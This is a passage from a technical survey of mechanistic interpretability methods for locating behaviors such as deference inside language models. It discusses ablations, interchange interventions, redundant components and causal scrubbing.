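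The exact figure deserves little weight. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the main labels under human oversight. The team checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of those. When the same model relabeled every claim with a fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%. It ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across seven language models. The models' agreement on the strength of each claim's wording was also below the team's preset threshold.

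The standards are inconsistent. The instructions to the labeling models treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats it as a claim of association. Interchange interventions count as interventional evidence in the instructions and as counterfactual evidence in the checklist. If a paper reports a high IIA and concludes that a subspace "encodes" deference, its wording is too strong under the instructions and weaker than the evidence allows under the checklist.

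Lin and Liu (2026) looked for these assumptions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They object that researchers report a score, such as IIA, as support for a causal claim without saying what must be true for the score to support it. For DAS, one such assumption is that the search found a real correspondence rather than an artifact of its optimization.

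In Lin and Liu's main audit of ten papers, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of these assumptions. Five treated a score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. In a second audit of 30 papers, none had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between their two coders.

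This evidence is also limited. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them. The coders of the 30 papers saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. A section in the body of a paper would not appear there, so they were almost certain to find none. Neither audit estimates how many claims about location are false.

The proposed remedy doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

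1. Say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions, with reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, offer a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

The proposal that papers include a section defending their assumptions comes from economics, where authors routinely do this for causal estimates. Its proponents acknowledge that such a section could become boilerplate. For a claim that rests on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the assumption that most needs defending is the choice of which maps to allow between the network and the causal model.

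### Restricting the maps

Allowing only linear maps is the easiest way to make a match informative again. In the experiments on hierarchical equality, rotations distinguished early layers from late ones when more powerful maps could not. In the larger Pythia model, rotations fitted well only after training. If a rotation scores well in a trained model and poorly in a copy with random weights, that is evidence that training put something at that location. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) partly justify the restriction to linear maps on the grounds that later parts of a system can readily use linearly available information.

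A researcher who assumes linearity will miss variables that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear method could still move the day from one run to another by swapping the whole plane. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences are a harder case. They add together vectors whose directions indicate the symbols and whose sizes indicate the positions, so a single line can hold two symbols at once. Geiger and colleagues knew of no demonstration that a causal variable takes a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model. This is some reassurance, but most researchers have searched only with linear methods.

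Restricting researchers to linear maps addresses the theorem, but it does not establish that a location is the only one. The 159 perfect pairings in the XOR network used sets of neurons, which are simpler than rotated directions. Rotations also sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the answer.

A more flexible approach permits complex maps but penalizes their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, because a powerful probe can memorize its training examples. They proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random labels, reporting how accuracy rises with complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on a solution.

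For localization, this approach at least allows comparisons. A layer where a rotation gives an IIA of 90% is a better candidate for the location of deference than a layer that needs an eight-layer network to reach the same score. But if a rotation gives 90% in one layer of the model and a two-layer map gives 97% in another, no principle determines how many points of IIA the map's extra layer is worth. Méloux and colleagues similarly doubt that the simplest circuit should be preferred, since one additional neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

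### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table is useless for inputs that are not in it, so new prompts can expose a false match if they differ enough from the prompts used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores for untrained models on prompts not used to train the map. The maps failed only in a further experiment, in which the training and test prompts shared no names.

A useful test must therefore change something that should not affect the variable. If a researcher learned a map for *D* from questions about capitals, the test could use medical questions, with opinions that never occurred in the training prompts. Geiger and colleagues cite an encouraging case in which Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps, and the results helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

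Passing such a test is good evidence that the researcher has found something the model uses across topics, though it doesn't rule out a second location that would also pass. A failure is harder to interpret. The map may have memorized its training prompts, which would mean the original location was wrong. Or the model may defer in a different way on medical questions, which would mean the location was right for questions about capitals but the claim was too broad.

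### What a component must do to represent something

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but do not treat it as a refutation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the two match, so almost every network implements almost every algorithm that solves its task. An experimenter can use the map to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables, which is all that a minimal interventionist account of explanation requires. They add that many claims that a network implements an algorithm are true but explain very little.

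An example from their paper shows that, with this concession, a variable can correspond to an operation on a circuit rather than to a part of it. The circuit performs the hierarchical equality task with two intermediate units. One records whether the first two shapes match, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. The other computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies it. With a suitable map, this circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But to set the variable "the first pair matches", the experimenter has to replace the second unit's rule with one that depends only on the last two shapes.

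Philosophers who write about representation usually ask for more than a match. Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements for a component to represent a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, a component that represents the user's insistence should be able to register a mild suggestion as insistence and make the model defer by mistake.

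An imperfect IIA is harder to interpret if a component can misrepresent a variable. Suppose that swaps match the high-level model 97% of the time. The component may represent insistence but get it wrong in some cases, or it may represent a slightly different, more awkward variable that fits every case. The second description is more accurate, but it implies that the component is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may still be the better explanation, particularly if it is a better guide to new cases.

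They illustrate this with a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, the skill should extend to pairs of arrows. If it doesn't, the child's internal state represents at most sameness within a narrow range of pictures. A component that represents the decision to defer should likewise take the right value when the model encounters a new topic or way of insisting. Geiger and colleagues expect this only if the map picks out parts that are native to how the system works.

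This gives "located" some content again, since a claim about location now implies predictions that could fail. But it doesn't specify in advance which maps respect the native parts of a given network. Geiger and colleagues think the answer depends partly on how the system learns, and that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks and across sets of tasks.

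## What it shows when several routes produce the same behavior

More than one component can represent the decision to defer. If another component can also produce deference, ablating the first may change nothing, and whether the first is a location of the behavior then depends on which view one takes.

### Either component, or both together

Two components, A and B, can each be on or off. The model defers if at least one is on in an OR arrangement, and only if both are on in an AND arrangement. The table gives the probability of necessity (PN) when both start on, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) when both start off.

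| Arrangement | PN of A alone | PN of the pair | PS of A alone | PS of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under OR, B still produces the deference when A is switched off, so A has a PN of 0. Under AND, switching A on has no effect while B is off, so A has a PS of 0. B has the same scores as A. A test that requires both necessity and sufficiency therefore rejects A and B individually in both arrangements, but accepts the pair.

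On a real set of prompts, B will be on for some and off for others. Suppose B is on for a share *b* of prompts, whether or not A is on. Then:

OR: PN of A = 1 − *b*, PS of A = 1

AND: PN of A = 1, PS of A = *b*

A's scores depend on how often B is on, although A works the same way in every case. In the earlier worked example, ablation stopped only 90 of 360 occurrences of a behavior. An OR arrangement would explain this if B was on in the other 270. A researcher who happened to use only prompts where B is off would measure a PN of 1 for A.

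A causal model with A and B as separate variables and the right rule for combining them predicts all of these results. The four possible inputs (both on, only A, only B, neither) give 16 pairs of base and source, and a researcher can swap A, B or both in each pair, which makes 48 swaps. The model matches the network on all of them. If the rule is OR, for example, the model predicts that turning A off changes nothing while B is on. If the network still defers after that swap, the result supports the causal model, even though it counts against A in the two-way test.

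Interchange interventions also show that it is a mistake to locate deference in A alone. Suppose the causal model has a single variable, whether to defer, and the researcher pairs it with A. The model then matches the network on only 12 of 16 swaps, in either arrangement. If the researcher pairs the variable with A and B together, the model matches on all 16, but it doesn't predict what happens when only A or only B is changed.

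The stricter view thus requires that a component always matter, while the causal abstraction view requires a correct account of when it matters. The causal abstraction view is more useful to a developer who wants to remove deference, because it identifies which components to ablate together. But researchers must find B before they can write the two-variable model.

### Causes that single ablations miss

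Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that the usual experiments systematically miss causes like A and B. The argument starts from a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so someone who removes one throw at a time would conclude that neither throw broke it.

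In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases in a network by freezing B at its normal value while ablating A, as the geneticist did with the second gene complex.

| | Ablate A | Ablate A and freeze B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination (A and B both active) | Behavior continues | Behavior continues | Behavior stops |
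| Preemption (B active only if A fails) | Behavior continues | Behavior stops | Behavior stops |

Mueller writes that in preemption, simple ablations would find the first cause and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup completely replaces the first cause, ablating the first cause doesn't change the output, and the experimenter misses both.

Testing combinations of components would solve the problem, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for such work, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. There are far more combinations of neurons. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one component at a time, and using more varied prompts. Varied prompts could distinguish a component that responds to geography from one that responds to politics, which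 may have the same effect on questions about countries but different effects elsewhere.

Besides ablating a component's activity where it is present, Mueller recommends injecting it where it is normally absent. A component counts as a cause if ablation weakens the behavior *or* injection produces it, whereas the two-way test requires both. Under Mueller's rule, A and B count as causes in both arrangements, through injection under OR and through ablation under AND. However, the rule also admits components that pass only the injection test, including some that can produce the behavior but normally play no part in it. This makes it good for listing candidates but weak for deciding where a behavior is.

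Mueller also warns that dependence may not carry through a chain of causes. In one example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have survived without it. The boulder both endangers the hiker and makes the hiker duck, and these two effects cancel. Similarly, ablating a component that has a backup removes the component's own contribution but also brings in the backup's.

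Dependence passes along a chain of components if every path from the first component to the output runs through the second, and the first can produce each of the second's possible values. The entire residual stream can be such a bottleneck. Mueller sees no reason to expect one among neurons or attention heads, which researchers can interpret more easily.

A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will therefore miss some of the steps that lead to them. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a very small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study that Mueller co-authored had found a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but its circuit did not show how the model computes this feature. Mueller then searched for whatever affects the feature rather than the output, and found features for particular numbers,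 which feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. Similarly, a component that registers how insistent a user sounds could affect the decision to defer on every prompt, but ablating it would not change the answer whenever the user's claimed expertise was enough alone.

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated exact overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to a score, so each makes some measurable difference even when others have similar effects. Preemption was better documented.

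### How networks make up for a missing part

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers respond.

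In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that adds 10 points lowers the score by only about 3.

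Two equations show how this can happen. Let *x* be the ablated part's contribution, which normally equals *u*, and let *f* be the response of later parts. The output is then *y* = *x* + *f*.

Erasure: *f* = −*x*, so *y* is always 0

Self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise, so *y* is always *u*

Ablating *x* leaves *y* unchanged under both self-repair and erasure. In self-repair, a second source supplies what is missing. In erasure, a later part of the network was already cancelling *x*'s contribution, so *y* stays the same without a second source. Both occurred in Chinchilla, and the balance between them shifted with depth. Around layer 23 of 32, where a layer's direct effect was most closely related to the compensation, almost all of the response came from feed-forward blocks that had stopped erasing.

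Researchers who had seen similar behavior in GPT-2 small suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor networks with backups. But dropout cannot explain the behavior in Chinchilla, whose developers did not use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components even without dropout, but they leave the question open.

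More recent work has made backups easier to find. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads are mainly responsible for naming the right person in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and earlier research had documented eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of ranking the 141 other heads. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking them by how much each head's importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the figure to 94%. This strongly supports Mueller's point, although researchers must already know the main heads to use the method.

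Whether these heads are backups in the ordinary sense is now in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. In their account, the later component was responding to the main one all along, in proportion to its signal, and ablation only reveals this. They tested the idea by changing the signal gradually. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement, as in an interchange intervention). They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict:

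contribution = *own* + γ × λ

A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise, whereas a component that responds in proportion gives a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. The proportion may not be typical, because they had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule.

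The straight line is good evidence against a switch, at least within this range of signals. It doesn't rule out a second route, because whether one exists depends on the other term, *own*. In the following invented case, the main component contributes 10 points, and there are two possible counterweights, both with γ = −4.

| Signal | Main component | Counterweight with *own* = 0 | Counterweight with *own* = 4 |
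|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (intact) | 10 | −4 | 0 |
| λ = 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The total falls from 6 to 0 with the first counterweight and from 10 to 4 with the second. Only the second supports the behavior after the ablation, because it draws on a difference between true and false statements that reaches it by another path. Yet the loss is 6 points in both cases, which makes it look as if the network repaired 4 of the 10 each time. To find out whether a behavior has a second location, a researcher therefore has to measure what remains once the main component's signal is gone, not only how much smaller the loss was than expected.

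*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. The experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As they did so, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copying did so less, until the suppression had almost vanished after the tenth removal. In another experiment, they left the retrieval heads in place and removed only the direct contribution of these heads to the input of selected later heads. The backup heads barely responded, so the loss of this direct input cannot be what triggers them.

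McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the ones that compensate for its loss. The answer should be the first if the claim is about how the model normally produces a behavior, but it has to include both if the claim is about what a developer must change to remove the behavior.

### The same problem in the brain

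Neuroscientists, who faced this problem decades earlier, use the word degeneracy for the ability of different systems to produce the same result. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup with either hand, which a person can still do after injuring one of them. Using both hands at once would be redundancy, which is closer to overdetermination. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* uses the example of reading aloud. A reader can recognize a whole word or work out its sound from the spelling, and someone who loses the first ability can often fall back on the second.

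Degeneracy ended a neuroscience research program that resembled the two-way test. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that researchers regarded brain damage as the best evidence of which regions a task requires, and brain scans as the best evidence of which regions are enough for it. They hoped to identify the necessary and sufficient regions for each task by combining the two, but gave up when they accepted that any given behavior may have no such region.

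Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, write the possibilities as logical rules. If either of two regions can support an ability, a patient loses it only when both are damaged. If the ability needs both regions, a patient loses it when either is damaged. An OR rule for normal function therefore becomes an AND rule for damage, and vice versa, which is easy to overlook when interpreting ablations.

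People also differ in which route they rely on, so damage to the same region may cause a symptom in some patients but not in others, and an average over the group can hide a real effect. A network may likewise rely on different routes for different prompts. A PN of 0.5 could mean that a component supplies half of what every prompt needs, or that it is necessary for half of the prompts and irrelevant to the rest. Reporting results for each prompt would help distinguish these cases.

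Seghier and Price prefer to call brain regions "critical" rather than "necessary", partly because identifying one region as necessary doesn't imply that the others are unnecessary. Also, a patient may recover, which raises the question of whether the damaged region was ever necessary. A network with fixed weights doesn't recover over months, so any compensation must come from components that are already there. Researchers can also ablate A, B and both on the same prompt, whereas a neurologist has to wait for patients with the right combination of injuries. Degeneracy is therefore a weaker reason to give up on localization in networks than in brains, but it is just as strong a reason to test components together as well as individually.

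### A direction that accounts for most of a behavior

Four studies from the second half of 2026 tested both necessity and sufficiency, and each got a different result. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared how models from six developers respond to mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The study examined the internals of only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 58 of 100 requests and asked for clarification on the other 42.

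Jalal-Kamali made a steering vector for clarifying questions at layer 40, using 50 of the requests, and tested it on the other 50. Depending on how strongly the vector was added, the model asked clarifying questions on 0% to 86% of the test requests, compared with 40% without steering. At the highest strength, it asked on 43 requests instead of 20. At least 23 of the 30 requests it had been answering must have changed, which puts PS at 0.77 or more. But at that strength the vector was about as long as the typical activation it was added to. At a quarter of that strength, the rate rose only to 50%.

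To test necessity, Jalal-Kamali removed the vector's direction from every layer, then repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data swapped.

| | Clarifying questions before | After removing the direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first half, the ablation stopped 14 of the 21 clarifying questions and caused 2 new ones. In the second half, it stopped 18 of 23 and caused none. PN is therefore 0.67 for the first half and 0.78 for the second. The random direction is a useful control because removing it changed the wording of most responses but hardly changed how often the model asked for clarification.

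The behavior might have survived on some questions because of a second route, but there are other explanations. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so each only approximates what they share, and the ablation may have left some of the signal. The direction may also partly represent how ambiguous a request is. A classifier could predict Llama's choice with 72% accuracy from the activations of a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, compared with 87% from Llama's own. Fitting a new direction after the ablation, using only the surviving cases, would help distinguish a second route from an incomplete ablation.

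Refusal may also involve more than one direction, according to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026).

### Six neurons that can replace one another

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest OR-like case so far. The researchers used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that are repeatedly influential on the same prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After the word "an", these neurons promote words that begin with a vowel. When the researchers set all six to zero, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

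They measured the damage by KL divergence, which compares the model's original probabilities *p* for the next token with its probabilities *q* after the intervention:

KL = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

It is 0 if nothing has changed. The table gives the median over 8,000 prompts that end in "an". In the last two rows, the researchers also kept four neurons that are influential on a large share of all prompts.

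| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all feed-forward neurons except the four | 3.15 |
| Remove all feed-forward neurons except the four and the six | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The group is therefore necessary. It is also sufficient in a limited sense, because it can replace about 86,000 neurons in those six layers as long as the attention heads and all other layers keep working.

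Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, removing every other neuron in the six layers except the four. With all six present, the mean KL was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so no single member is necessary. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The strongest neuron alone brought it down to 0.68, even though removing that neuron from the full group had almost no effect.

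Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". It is close to the overdetermination for which Mueller could not give an example in 2024, since the six neurons are active together and any five are enough. It is not a pure OR, because no single neuron fully restores the prediction. Ablating these neurons one at a time in the same setting would have missed them all, although together they determine whether the model follows a basic rule of English.

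By contrast, in a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy varies, so researchers need to measure it for each behavior rather than assume or ignore it. It is also uncertain how common such compact groups are. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

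### Necessary heads that are not enough

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads*, found an AND-like pattern when they studied three models that answer questions about images, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The questions were about whether one object is left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. Each image was paired with one in which the two objects had swapped places, which reversed the correct answer.

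Stöhr and colleagues copied the output of each attention head from the run on one image into the run on its partner and ranked the heads by how far this moved the answer. They then ablated growing sets of top-ranked heads, setting each to its average output, and calculated how much of the behavior remained:

share remaining = (score with some heads ablated − score with all ablated) / (normal score − score with all ablated)

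Ablating a median of 1 head out of 272 in Gemma 3, 7 out of 832 in Ministral 3, and 12 out of 1,152 in InternVL 3.5 removed at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Random rankings of the heads did not reproduce this effect, so it depended on which heads were ablated.

When Stöhr and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping only the top heads and ablating the rest, most sets preserved none of the behavior. More than half of the behavior survived only when they kept 71 to 100% of all heads. They conclude that the computation is spread across the model even though a few heads are indispensable.

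This failure is limited evidence against localization, because answering the question also requires a model to read it, identify the objects and produce a suitable word, and ablating 99% of the heads probably disrupts all of that. Copying one head's output between two otherwise intact runs leaves those other steps working. When tested this way, the best head in Gemma had a recovery score of 1.0, where 1 normally means that the copied output restores the answer completely. The best heads in the other models scored 0.32 and 0.26. The Gemma head may therefore be sufficient to change the answer from "left" to "right" but far from sufficient to answer the question.

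Both results are correct, but they support different claims. Copying is the relevant test if "located" means that the component carries the variable *left or right*. If it means that the component performs the whole task by itself, the relevant test is to keep that component and ablate everything else. Few small components are likely to pass this second test in a model whose parts all rely on one another. Researchers who require sufficiency should specify which test they mean.

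The few necessary heads were also good places to intervene. Amplifying the difference each already made between opposite positions raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. On general questions about images, the average F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by at most 1.9 points, which is some evidence that the intervention was specific.

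### A circuit with a second channel

Of the four studies, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* comes closest to satisfying both halves of the stricter view. The behavior is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". In Pythia-1b, the researchers reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons process the subject, the head carries the information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight affect the choice of verb. Some of these eight work against agreement, like the counterweights described above.

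The measure is the model's preference for the verb that fits the original sentence, as a difference in log probabilities. It was 3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for its partner with the other number. Ablating the circuit with averages reduced the preference to 0.76, and an interchange with the partner sentence moved it to −2.29:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

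For comparison, the researchers intervened on everything in the layers and positions they were considering, which contained about 6,000 times as many neurons, and got 83% and 88%. The small circuit therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect in that region, and the rest of the effect lies outside the region. The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia, scoring 73% and 82%, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

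Within the attention head, distributed alignment search found a single direction with necessity and sufficiency both at 71%. The other 255 dimensions of the head's output scored slightly below zero on both. Testing those dimensions is a better control than testing a random direction, because they cover everything else the head could have contributed.

A second attention head, in layer 15, also carries some of the agreement signal, and the researchers say they have not described the complete mechanism. The location also moved during training. The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried the signal. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. The model's accuracy hardly changed, at 99% early on and 95% at the end. In ten training runs of a smaller model, the three most important heads were never the same early in training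 as at the end. A correct claim about where one version of a model computes agreement may therefore be false of the next version, even if the two behave alike.

### Which criteria the studies met

The table compares the four results with the criteria of the first three views.

| Study | Component | Reliable control | Necessary | Sufficient | Matches a causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalal-Kamali | One direction | Yes, strongest with a large vector | Mostly (PN 0.67 and 0.78) | Mostly, by steering | Not tested |
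| Shilov and colleagues | Six neurons | Not tested by steering | As a group, but no single neuron | Within six layers | Not tested |
| Stöhr and colleagues | About 1% of heads or fewer | Modest gains in accuracy | Yes | Not if the other heads are ablated | Only single swaps between paired images |
| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | 18 neurons and one head | Yes, by interchange | Mostly (78%) | Mostly (83%) | Partly, for one variable |

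No component fully meets every criterion. The entries under "sufficient" are also not comparable, because they come from three kinds of test: adding a vector, keeping a component while removing others, and swapping values between runs. A component could pass one kind of test and fail another, as the best head in Gemma seems to.

The last column is the weakest. The agreement study swapped values between sentences that differ only in number, so a component that encodes "the subject is plural" would pass as easily as one that encodes "the verb should be *are*". None of the studies specified a causal model in which two or more components could each produce the behavior, though all four found signs that it depends on more than one.

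The tests on subsets of the six neurons come closest to providing the data for such a model. One pair that includes the strongest neuron leaves a KL above 0.5, so not every pair is enough. A pair without that neuron lowers the KL to about 0.2, as low as or lower than three of the pairs with it. A weighted vote might fit better, with each neuron counting for a different amount and the total having to pass a threshold. If it did, it would predict which combinations a developer could remove without effect and which would change the network's grammar. To satisfy the causal abstraction view, it would also have to predict what happens when a researcher swaps the neurons' values between real prompts instead of setting them to zero.

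## Whether the test may put the network in states it never reaches

Setting neurons to zero can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce, and its response there may reveal little about how it handles real text. Interchange interventions take every value from a real run, but they can still combine values that never occur together. A search for the most effective direction can find one that works by creating such combinations.

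### What takes the component's place

The result of an ablation can depend entirely on the replacement value. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on prompts where the model defers and 2 on all others, with equal numbers of each, and the later layers produce deference if the value is above 2.5. Five common replacements give five different results, even though the component completely controls deference.

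| Replacement | Deferring prompts on which deference stops | Other prompts on which it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0% |
| The average, 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Its own value plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1) | 7% | 31% |
| Its value on a random prompt | 50% | 50% |
| Its value on a matched prompt of the opposite kind | 100% | 100% |

On the deferring prompts, zero ablation gives a probability of necessity (PN) of 1 and mean ablation gives 0. The last column shows why they differ: mean ablation preserves deference on these prompts, but also causes it on all the others. A researcher who tests only prompts with the behavior will miss that second effect.

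Replacing an activation with its average lowers the risk of producing activations that never occur in normal operation, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes, but doesn't remove it. The average here is 3, a value that no prompt gives this component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe another problem, which arises when researchers calculate a separate average for each position in the text. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the average there is that prompt's own value, and the replacement restores the information it was supposed to remove. Li and Janson instead use the constant that minimizes the model's loss, so the remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant.

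*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to each grammatical contrast, setting them either to zero or to an average activation. In five of seven models, the resulting losses of accuracy correlated at about 0.99. This is weak evidence that the choice of replacement value doesn't matter, because the experimenters used one average for all units, and in those models it was almost exactly zero, which made the two ablations nearly the same. In GPT-2, where average activations were often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.54. Across models, mean ablation of the selected units reduced performance by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units.

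The choice between zero and mean ablation affected the conclusion of *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which tested whether certain attention heads are necessary for reasoning. Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the variation around it. In preliminary experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the researchers used zero ablation. A large effect from zero ablation shows that the model needs something the head supplies, but that something could be the same on every prompt. The paper therefore claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

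Zeroing can also make an irrelevant component look necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing a component that plays no part in a task can disturb later components that do. In its experiments, preserving the model's performance required keeping more of the model under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

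Even "set this head to zero" is ambiguous. An attention block computes each head's output, then mixes the outputs with a matrix, so code that zeroes a slice of the block's final output removes a small part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with zeroing a head before the mixing. On a copying task, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

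In other cases the choice of replacement matters little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed important for school math problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. In *Successor Heads* (2023), values from other prompts gave much the same results as averages. A researcher has to try more than one replacement to know whether the choice matters.

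### Causal scrubbing

A value from a random prompt is real, but it may change much more than the variable under study. Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses the hypothesis itself to choose replacements. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

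1. Write the hypothesis as a graph of variables and pair each variable with a component.
2. Choose a base input and work out the value of every variable on it.
3. Resample the activations behind each component, using other inputs that leave all the variables in the hypothesis unchanged.
4. Give every component that the hypothesis leaves out its value on a random input.
5. Check whether the average output stays the same.

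Suppose the hypothesis is that a component carries *D*, the decision to defer. In the base prompt, the user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The experimenter could replace the component's value with its value from a run in which the model defers to someone who insists that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey. *D* is on in both runs, so the model should still answer "Sydney". If it answers "Istanbul", the component carries the finished answer. An interchange test could instead take the value from the Canadian prompt, where *D* is off, and predict that the answer changes to "Canberra".

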